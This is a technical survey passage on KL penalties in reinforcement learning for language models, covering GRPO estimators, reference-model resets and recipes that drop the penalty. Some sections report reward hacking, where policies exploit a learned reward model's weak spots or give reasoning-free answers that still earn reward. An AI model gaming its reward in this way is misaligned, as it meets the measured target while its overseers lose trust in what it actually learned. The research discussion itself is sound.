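Even a per-token weight is an approximation. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. If each of 1,000 tokens had become 1% more probable, the weight on the last token would be about 21,000 instead of 1.01. Such large weights make the gradient extremely noisy, so practical methods accept some bias. *A Comedy of Estimators* therefore treats none of its four combinations as unbiased on stale samples and compares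 them only by experiment.

DeepSeek uses other safeguards against stale samples:

- It removes a response from the reward part of the objective if the response scored below its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.
- It takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the software that generated the response, which can calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software.
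- If the sampler excluded improbable tokens, it applies the same exclusions to the current policy when calculating the ratios.

Asynchronous training makes the samples even staler, because some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of asynchrony with β = 0.005. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, where K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every evaluation. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

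### Adding the later log-ratios to GRPO

GRPO could subtract the KL from the reward, as PPO does, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation interferes with this. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), Jiarui Yao and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 base models, and training collapsed on all of them.

They argue that the penalty distorts the group's mean and standard deviation and merges the separate log-ratios into one number that every token shares. For a fully flexible policy, the posterior is the only fixed point of this update, as the section on PPO and GRPO showed, so a wrong target probably doesn't explain the collapse. The collapse more likely happens because normalization magnifies the penalty when every answer in a group is correct. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the runs that stayed stable with K1 in the reward did not divide by the standard deviation.

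Yao and colleagues instead compute the normalized advantage from the original reward and then subtract the penalty separately for each token:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}-\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_{i,s}$$

This sum is the same one that appears in the sequence-level gradient. The program already has the log-ratios, so the change takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through the model. PPO's importance ratio then multiplies the whole expression, so the penalty gets the same per-token correction for stale samples as the reward does.

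The table compares three methods on two competition-mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, by the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Base model | Test | GRPO without KL | GRPO with KL in the loss | Future-KL variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
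| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The variant did clearly better on the largest model, worse on the 4-billion-parameter one, and about the same on the smallest. The reported standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points come from resampling the test answers, so they don't measure variation between training runs. On the largest model, the variant also ended with higher entropy and less policy drift than the other methods.

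The estimator matters here too. K3 is never negative, so its sum from any token onward is always a penalty, whereas K1 can also credit tokens that lead to text more likely under the reference model than under the policy. Yao and colleagues therefore use K1 by default.

Even with the correct sequence-level KL gradient, this method doesn't reach the tilted posterior. It divides the reward by σ but not the penalty, so each prompt keeps the altered temperature described earlier.

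### What the training libraries do

A developer who sets only β may get any of these penalties, depending on the library and its settings. Tang and Munos named the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct among those whose implementations the gradient errors might affect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that many frameworks favour K3 over K1. Another widely used library, verl, offers the loss described earlier that combines K3's value with K2's gradient, but this is still a per-token loss.

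*A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put K1 in the reward. In verl and SkyRL, the user turns on a flag that puts the penalty in the reward and selects K1, the plain log-ratio, as the estimator. In OpenRLHF, the user selects K1 and leaves off a flag that would move the penalty into the loss. Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss term.

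## Resetting the reference model during training

Every result so far assumes a frozen reference model. Some recipes instead replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the policy, which is called a reference reset. The KL penalty then measures the distance from that copy, so the policy can move further from the original model with little penalty.

### What a reset does to the target

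Suppose training runs in rounds at the same β, solves each round exactly, and resets the reference between rounds. The first round ends at the original reference model tilted by exp(r/β). The second round multiplies that result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted posterior at temperature β/k. On the three-answer prompt, with a reference accuracy of 20% and β = 0.5, the rounds give these results.

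| Rounds at β = 0.5 | Single run with the same result | Accuracy | KL from the original model (nats) | KL from the current reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β = 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | β = 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| 3 | β = 0.167 | 99% | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 5 | β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | under 0.001 |

Each of these policies is on the optimal frontier, and the two correct answers keep their 3 to 1 ratio. Exact rounds therefore move the policy along the frontier but never above it. The last column is the KL that a training program would log. After three rounds, the logged KL is 0.04 nats, although the policy is 1.54 nats from the original model. The sum of the first three logged values also understates this distance, at only 0.74 nats.

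### Unfinished rounds and resets at every step

In practice, each round stops before reaching its optimum. On the ideal path described earlier, a round of length t tilts its reference by exp(s·r), with s = (1 − $e^{-\beta t}$)/β. The next round starts from the resulting policy, so the exponents add. With β = 0.5, three rounds of length 2 each contribute s = 1.26, and accuracy reaches 92%. A single run of length 6 without resets reaches 63%, and training it longer would not raise accuracy past 65%.

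The formula also shows that, on the ideal path, k rounds of length t at β end at exactly the same policy as one run of length kt at β/k. Resetting the reference therefore gives the same result as weakening the penalty, in the same total training time. If resets work better in practice, the cause must be something the ideal path leaves out, such as sampling noise, ordinary gradients, a limited network or an inexact KL gradient.

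When the reference changes at every step, each round is too short for the penalty to pull the policy back. If each step solves its KL-regularized problem exactly, the update is $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is called policy mirror descent. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) gives the same formula for control tasks, with an estimate of future reward in place of r. β sets only the size of each step. The tilt grows by 1/β per step without limit, so with a 0/1 reward the policy approaches 100% accuracy whatever β is.

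The penalty also no longer refers to the original model, so it doesn't correct distortions from earlier rounds. The earlier misshapen policy has probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02, which puts the ratio between the correct answers at about 31:1. With a frozen reference, further training would bring that ratio back to 3:1. If the developer resets the reference to this policy, an exact round at β = 0.5 gives 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, and the ratio stays at about 31:1 in every later round.

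*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has an update that avoids this by penalizing distance from both the original model and the current policy. For a single response, and writing β for the original-model penalty and η for the learning rate, it is

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta\eta}\;\pi_t^{\,1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,r}$$

The update's fixed point, where $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$, is the tilted posterior at temperature β, so each step is limited but the target stays the same. With β and η both 0.5, each update removes a quarter of any distortion in the log-ratios, and eight updates would bring the 31:1 ratio down to about 3.8:1.

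### A theoretical case for resets

Ordinary gradient ascent can lose the best response even as the average reward rises. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0, a common answer 0.9 and a rare answer 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is −0.146, 0.119 and 0.027. The softmax subtracts the probability-weighted average of these rates, 0.057, so the rare answer's log-probability falls at a rate of 0.030. It falls despite having the highest reward because the common answer's logit rises more than four times as fast.

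Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the severe form of this effect coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to produce an optimal response, which is 5 for the original three-answer prompt. In a problem they construct, the base model needs at most 6 draws on average, but gradient ascent first makes the optimal response exponentially rare. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε, so going from 1% to 0.25% below the maximum doubles the exponent.

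The result assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters cause the collapse. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent it. For the policy to get within ε of the maximum, β must be on the order of ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only once the optimal response's probability is almost zero.

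They propose combining a strong penalty with resets. The penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting point, where the problem is easy, and the resets let the small tilts accumulate. In a simulation with exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving, and the reward rose faster than without resets. They also prove that the number of samples and steps needed by several stylized versions of PPO and GRPO depends on the base model's coverage.

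Those proofs cover policies that are linear in frozen features, and the collapse occurs on a problem designed to cause it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect the same effect in real training, but the theory doesn't show how common it is. The recipe also depends on each round changing the policy only slightly. With a very weak penalty, a single round could damage the policy, and the next round would use that damaged policy as its reference.

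### NVIDIA's prolonged training

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reinforcement learning run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, and took about 16,000 GPU hours.

The team observed that the KL term could dominate the loss as training continued, leaving the policy with smaller and smaller useful updates. With a frozen reference, the KL term penalizes every departure from the starting model, including beneficial ones, so the penalty grows as the policy improves. The team therefore periodically copied the current policy into the reference and reinitialized the optimizer, which discards its running averages of past gradients.

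This account is incomplete because the coefficient is so small. With β = 0.0001, a response would need a KL of 10,000 nats to cancel a reward of 1. But NVIDIA's loss used the K3 estimator, which has very large gradients on tokens that have become rare under the policy. When a sampled token is 10,000 times less probable under the policy than under the reference, its penalty is as strong as a normalized advantage of 1, even after multiplication by β. The team also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more common. A few such tokens could have produced the spikes in KL that preceded some of the resets, although NVIDIA doesn't test this explanation.

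The training consisted of eight consecutive runs, and the team chose the reset points by watching validation scores:

- Run 1 covered four of the five task types. When the team extended it, scores on competition programming dropped sharply.
- Run 2 began with a reset and kept the same setup, and the validation scores resumed their rise.
- Runs 3 to 5 added instruction-following data and then a penalty for responses that never ended.
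- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32 and included two more resets.
- Run 8 doubled the context window to 16,000 tokens and went back to 16 responses.

The data and rewards changed between runs, so the reset formula must use each run's own reward. If every run had converged, the final policy would be the original model tilted by the sum of these rewards, each divided by β. Changing the reward in a later run would add to the earlier tilts without erasing them.

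On average, the final model beat its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answer in the wrong kind of tag. These gains are for the whole recipe, and NVIDIA tested sampling temperature, clipping and prompt filtering separately but not resets. The closest evidence on resets is the comparison between the extended Run 1 and Run 2, where the optimizer changed at the same time as the reference model.

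### Resets against weaker penalties in RLHF

Johannes Ackermann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold scores. They trained the proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They trained the policies with Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's two divisions, and in the reset runs they replaced the reference every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for each method, and for the Pythia 1B model they searched between 0.03 and 0.08 with a frozen reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets.

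The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | Frozen reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better on three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, they achieved a higher gold score than any fixed β at the same KL from the initial model.

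Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets work only by weakening the penalty. They compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a frozen-reference run at β = 0.06, because five rounds at 0.3 ideally reach the same optimum as one run at 0.06. At step 1,200, the proxy rewards were fairly close, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Rounds lasted 200 steps, so the reset run had completed six rounds by then, which is ideally equivalent to one run at β = 0.05. That mismatch seems too small to explain the difference in gold reward.

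Another test kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round converged, this schedule would produce the same policies as resetting the reference. It clearly improved on a fixed β but didn't match resets.

The schedule's success is direct evidence that optimization was unfinished. Its last round has the same objective as a run that used the final β from the start, so the two would end at the same policy if both converged. The remaining gap between the schedule and the resets is harder to interpret, because the two have the same optimum only if the penalty is the exact KL. The team used the TRL library's standard penalty, which adds a K3 term to the loss. The K3 optimum isn't an exponential tilt, so repeated K3 rounds don't add up the way exact-KL rounds do, as the three-answer prompt shows when each response counts as a single choice.

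| Rounds k at β = 0.5 | Exact KL, with resets or a single run at β/k | K3 with resets | K3, single run at β/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.5% | 92% |

Even with perfect optimization, K3 with resets would end at a different policy from K3 with a schedule. With a learned reward, the two policies would differ in shape as well as temperature. Repeating the experiment with K1 in the reward would show how much of the gap comes from the estimator.

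The team's own explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp maxima of the reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in its score, and that a learned reward is least accurate there. Stochastic gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions, where gradients are small, but only late in training. In the reset runs, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward climbed, and fell once the reward had levelled off. The proxy model's error on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient norm, so the next round started from a policy whose responses the proxy scored more accurately.

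This account explains why longer rounds helped. In runs totaling 1,500 steps, more steps per reset generally gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward, though rounds of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use. But longer rounds also bring each policy closer to its own posterior, with less excess KL, which would produce the same result even if sharpness played no role. Another weakness is that the formal argument for sharpness assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses discrete tokens.

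Both explanations imply that the policy can keep changing in ways that affect the gold reward after the proxy reward stops rising. Resetting as soon as the proxy reward stalls would cut those changes short.

The advantage of resets didn't carry over fully to a second task. On general instructions judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, a frozen reference won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of comparisons at three model sizes, against 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets. In three repeats of the whole pipeline at the middle size, resets came out ahead only once. These runs stopped early based on the win rate, which may have left less time for the slow improvement within each round.

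### Moving-average references

A developer can also update the reference gradually. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, using DPO and two related methods that train on fixed preference pairs. Their hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Their soft update mixes the two sets of parameters at every step:

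$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

With smooth mixing, the original model's contribution to the reference shrinks quickly. At α = 0.6, one of the settings used, the original parameters have a weight of 0.01% after ten mixing steps.

The moving-average reference in the coding experiments by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, also leaves training without a fixed optimum. The reset algebra describes this case approximately if we treat the average as one of log-probabilities instead of parameters. If training solved the penalized problem at each step, the policy would be tilted by 1/β relative to the reference, and the reference would then move a fraction α of the way toward the policy. The reference's tilt would grow by α/β per step, as if the developer reset the reference at every step with a penalty of β/α. A smaller α slows this drift, but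 only α = 0 stops it.

With Pythia models on dialogue and summarization, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each variant with its frozen-reference version, using GPT-4 as the judge on 500 samples. For DPO, hard updates every 512 steps won more often than they lost in five of six comparisons, and soft updates did in three of six. On a chat benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate rose from 18.2% with plain DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones, although the plain DPO figure came from earlier published work.

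They also found higher quality scores at the same KL from the original model, and concluded that lowering β alone wasn't enough. Their explanation is specific to DPO, whose loss depends on how much further apart the policy places two responses than the reference does. The loss flattens as that gap grows. If training has begun to lower the probability of both responses in favour of text outside the data, the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Updating the reference closes the gap and restores the curvature.

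That explanation can't apply to GRPO, which trains on the policy's own samples. Ackermann and colleagues also found little benefit from hard updates in DPO. Across the paper's four summarization models, hard updates changed the win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains less because it has no separate reward model with sharp maxima to avoid.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, moves the policy back toward the initial model instead of moving the reference model toward the policy. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset undoes part of the policy's progress.

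### Reference updates at DeepSeek and Kimi

Huang, Jiang and colleagues name DeepSeek among the developers that reset the reference in GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. This gain comes from the whole training run, so it doesn't show how much the resets contributed. If a developer resets the reference n times and each round converges, the temperature of the target is β/(n + 1), not the published β, so readers need to know both β and the number of resets.

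The Kimi models are trained with a method that has no explicit resets, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that it performs them implicitly. The method uses a squared loss to fit the log-ratio between the new policy and a recent one to the reward minus a baseline, so the reference is always a recent policy. If the baseline were β log Z and the fit were exact, the new policy would be the tilted posterior relative to that recent policy, as in the regression method of Brantley and colleagues.

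A common baseline that takes less computation is the mean reward, but no policy can fit it exactly. On the three-answer prompt at β = 0.5, the mean reward is 0.20, while the exact baseline, β log Z, is 0.41. Fitting the log-ratios with the mean reward as the baseline would require probabilities that add up to 1.53. At β = 10, the two baselines are 0.200 and 0.208, and the required probabilities add up to 1.001. The mean reward is thus nearly exact when each update is small, and frequent changes of reference allow many small updates to add up to a large one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove for their linear policies that the method works with either baseline.

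## Reasoning RL without a KL term

Resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty. Many recipes for reasoning models remove it entirely by setting β to 0, so training maximizes only accuracy. Each prompt has exactly one best policy when β is positive, but it usually has infinitely many with a 0/1 reward and no penalty, and the details of training then determine which one the model approaches.

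### Every mixture of correct answers is optimal

Without the penalty, the objective on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that the average of this probability over prompts is pass@1, the success rate in a single attempt. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that any policy giving only correct answers is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The three-answer prompt has reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on being correct, is therefore one of many optima on this prompt.

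A small positive β would break this tie in favour of the filtered model, but Dymetman points out that nobody can train directly toward that model by minimizing KL(π‖filtered). The filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability, while a language model gives every response some probability, so this divergence is always infinite. KL(filtered‖π) is finite and shrinks to zero as a policy approaches the filtered model.

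### Natural and plain gradient ascent end in different places

When β = 0, exact natural-gradient ascent still passes only through tilted posteriors, so the two correct answers keep their 3 to 1 ratio. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of $e^t$ by time t, so accuracy reaches 99% at t = log(99/0.25) = 5.98. At that point the wrong answer has probability 0.01 and the correct answers have 0.74 and 0.25. These probabilities converge to 0, 0.75 and 0.25 as t increases.

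This limit is the filtered model, an ordinary Bayesian posterior with the reference model as the prior and a likelihood of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The run reaches it without a KL penalty.

Plain gradient ascent favours the common correct answer, as the section on stopping early showed, and we can calculate the ratio exactly. The softmax gradient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the rate at which each answer's logit θ changes. With c for the common correct answer, r for the rare one, w for the wrong one and p for accuracy,

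$$\frac{d\theta_c}{dt}=\pi_c(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\theta_r}{dt}=\pi_r(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\theta_w}{dt}=-\pi_w\,p$$

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that $e^{-\theta_c}d\theta_c=e^{-\theta_r}d\theta_r$, so the difference $e^{-\theta_r}-e^{-\theta_c}$ never changes. If the logits start as the logarithms of the reference probabilities, this difference is 1/0.05 − 1/0.15 = 13.33. Writing R for the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$ and a for $e^{\theta_c}$ turns it into

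$$R=1+13.33\,a$$

The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is also constant, and the product of their exponentials stays at 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.006. The odds of a correct answer are therefore

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{a^3(R+1)}{0.006\,R^2}$$

Setting the odds to 99 and solving the two equations together gives R = 38.5.

| Accuracy | Ratio, natural gradient | Ratio, plain gradient | Rare answer, natural gradient | Rare answer, plain gradient | Excess KL, plain gradient (nats) |
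|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 3 | 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.9 | 12.5% | 8.5% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 3 | 39 | 24.8% | 2.5% | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 120 | 25.0% | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| Limit | 3 | No limit | 25% | 0% | 0.29 |

Under plain gradient ascent, the rare answer gains probability until accuracy reaches about 65%, then loses it. At 99% accuracy, the policy gives the rare answer half as often as the reference model did, which no tilted posterior would do. Most of the distortion comes late, with the ratio tripling between 90% and 99% accuracy. This fits the view of diversity collapse as overtraining.

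The policy converges to always giving the common correct answer, but slowly. Reaching 99% accuracy takes a total step size of about 60, ten times what the natural gradient needs. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of iterations, and that the starting policy strongly affects the speed. In one of its three-action examples, ascent from a poor start first moved toward a suboptimal action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. When several actions tie for the best reward, the proof tracks only their combined probability, so it shows that accuracy converges to 100% but not how the policy divides its answers among the correct ones.

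GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't change this path. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) shows that when a prompt has one correct answer and the averages are exact, the GRPO update is the plain gradient multiplied by a number that depends only on accuracy. The same holds with several correct answers, because they all have the same advantage. With very large groups, the multiplier is about 10 at 99% accuracy, so GRPO moves faster through the region where the ratio grows most.

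A very weak KL penalty wouldn't prevent the distortion either. At 99% accuracy, the reward raises the logarithm of the ratio at a rate of 0.0094, while an exact KL penalty lowers it at 0.18β. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the reward's effect is about 50 times larger, so the ratio keeps growing. Stopping the growth at 99% accuracy would take a β of about 0.05. Even a tiny β would eventually restore the 3 to 1 ratio, but few runs train for that long.

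### What a neural network may change

A language model assigns logits to individual tokens rather than complete answers, so the result depends on how the answers split into tokens. Suppose the first token decides between wrong and correct, and the second decides between the two correct answers. Both choices at the second token lead to a reward of 1, so their average gradient is zero, and plain gradient ascent keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. In the earlier two-token example, where the first token is X or Y, plain gradient ascent ends with a ratio of about 8 to 1 at 99% accuracy. The same three answers, reward and update rule can therefore give a ratio of 3, 8 or 39 to 1.

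Sampling adds random drift. If all the correct responses in a group happen to give the common answer, the update favours that answer even where the average gradient is zero. A group with unusually many rare answers has the opposite effect. A KL penalty pulls the ratio between the answers' probabilities back after such shifts, but with β at 0 the shifts accumulate. An answer that has become very rare seldom appears in a group, so random drift rarely makes it common again.

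Because parameters are shared, an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The KL-regularized optimum doesn't explain collapse, so *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) looks for the cause in how probability moves between groups of similar solutions during training.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states a theorem that policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no penalty converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. On the three-answer prompt, that policy would be the filtered model, but plain gradient ascent moves away from it.

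The difference lies in a condition of the proof. Their argument splits each update into two parts:

1. Condition the current policy on being correct.
2. Fit the network to the resulting distribution.

The guarantee requires every fit to be exact, or the errors to add up to a finite total. With a separate logit for each answer, an exact fit would reach the filtered model in one update, while a small gradient step leaves an error of about 1 − p. This error shrinks exponentially under the natural gradient, so the total is finite, but it shrinks only as 1/(2t) under plain gradient ascent, so the total grows without limit and the guarantee doesn't apply. Shenfeld et al. also caution that neural networks generally don't satisfy another of the proof's conditions, which concerns the geometry of the set of policies the network can represent.

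### Who dropped the penalty, and why

*DAPO* (March 2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL term. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the starting model, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly, so the restriction "is not necessary". Dr. GRPO also set β to zero, as did smaller projects later. The table lists what several developers and researchers did and the reasons they gave.

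| Work | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, March 2025 | Removed | Long reasoning moves far from the starting model anyway |
| Gazal-R1, June 2025 | Removed | The policy diverges with or without it, the reference copy costs compute, and training is stable without it |
| *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, February 2026 | Removed | Correctness and length are directly measurable, so there is no learned reward to protect |
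| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Kept, with resets | Long runs move far from the starting model, so the reference must move too |
| NVIDIA's prolonged training, 2025 | Kept at 0.0001, with resets | Stability and more varied sampling |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Strength chosen for each domain | A weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics |

*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model and relies partly on earlier work for its claim about stability. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) concerns the narrower task of shortening a model's reasoning without losing accuracy.

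The DAPO experiments offer little evidence on the penalty itself. They started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a plain GRPO run that scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, then added changes one at a time:

| Change added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring responses that reached the length limit | 36% |
| A higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| A gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
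| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Replacing groups in which every answer scores the same | 50% |

None of these steps isolates the effect of removing the KL term. The 20-point gain shows that a recipe without the penalty can train a strong model, but not that removing the penalty contributed to the gain.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Policy drift is a weaker argument for dropping the KL term than it seems, because it doesn't show whether the drift is useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also says that a policy trained for thousands of steps can move far from the initial reference, but concludes that developers should update the reference periodically, which keeps the KL term.

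Suppose a prompt needs a style of long reasoning that the reference model uses once in a million responses. If the policy always uses that style but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within it, its KL divergence from the reference model is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by only 0.014, against a reward of 1, so an exact KL penalty of that strength would hardly discourage the change.

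In practice, changes in wording and format also add to a policy's KL. At 0.05 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution has a KL of 500 nats, which at β = 0.001 gives a penalty of half the reward. DAPO allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, so the total could be larger still. The K3 loss in standard GRPO adds to the problem because its gradients are very large on tokens that have become rare. These problems are better arguments for removing the usual penalty than the observation that reasoning models diverge, although a developer could instead fix the estimator or lower β.

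Verifiable rewards give a stronger argument for dropping the KL penalty, because they remove one of the two standard reasons for it. A program that compares the final answer with a known solution is equally accurate however the policy phrases its reasoning. But the penalty is also meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one answer, and that reason applies however accurate the reward is.

Verifiable rewards also have loopholes. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the Countdown number puzzle and found that weaker KL penalties led to shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. He attributes this to the length bias in GRPO's loss. The KL penalty had been masking this bias, which a larger reward for the required format countered directly.

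A KL penalty toward a frozen reference model requires a modest amount of extra memory and compute. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and has to process every sampled response once, but it doesn't generate text or need gradients. A penalty toward the policy that generated the batch needs neither the copy nor the extra pass, because the program already stores that policy's probabilities for the clipping ratio.

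### Evidence that the penalty still helps

In April 2026, Kaddour reported the worst failure without a KL penalty. He trained small transformers from scratch to reverse sequences of binary tokens, and gave a reward only if the whole output was right. At length 7, a random guess succeeds once in 128 attempts. The table gives the share of sequences with any mistake, with eight attempts per prompt.

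| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

Without the KL penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling. Kaddour concludes that the penalty is GRPO's main stabilizer when rewards are sparse.

Kaddour's penalty (with β = 0.04) measured the distance from the policy that had written the current batch, because models trained from scratch have no useful starting distribution to preserve. This result therefore doesn't show the value of a frozen reference model. The penalty has no gradient on the first pass, so it takes effect only when the algorithm reuses the batch. It limits the size of each step, but the policy can still move any distance over a long run. The learning rate was also 0.001, a thousand times DAPO's, although the optimizers differ. A recipe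 with smaller steps or a single pass over each batch might not need this penalty.

Another experiment by Kaddour supports that reading. When he removed every group whose responses all earned the same reward, the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. The advantages in these groups are zero, but on later passes their KL term had been pulling the policy back toward the one that generated the batch. DAPO also discards uniform groups, but it has no KL term, so keeping them would not have this effect.

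Evidence from larger models is milder and less precise. *APO* (2025) trained a vision-language model with and without the KL penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher at most steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, but its score began to fall late in training while the score with the penalty kept rising. The model trained with the penalty also did better on general benchmarks throughout. *APO* attributes the late decline to the model forgetting earlier knowledge. A short comparison on the training task would have favoured removing the penalty, which may help explain why developers disagree.

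Lian found that GRPO reached its highest accuracy on Countdown with moderate KL penalties, at β = 0.0075 and 0.01. Weaker penalties brought no improvement, and 0.04 was clearly worse. With DAPO's loss and groups of only two responses, the model performed poorly without a penalty and had much larger gradients than with one. Small groups give noisy advantages, so the penalty may matter more for them than for the groups of 16 that DAPO used.

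*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that pass@k declined markedly after GRPO without KL and after DAPO, but also after training with the usual reverse KL penalty, which complicates the case for restoring it. Penalties based on forward KL, KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π), or a related symmetric divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

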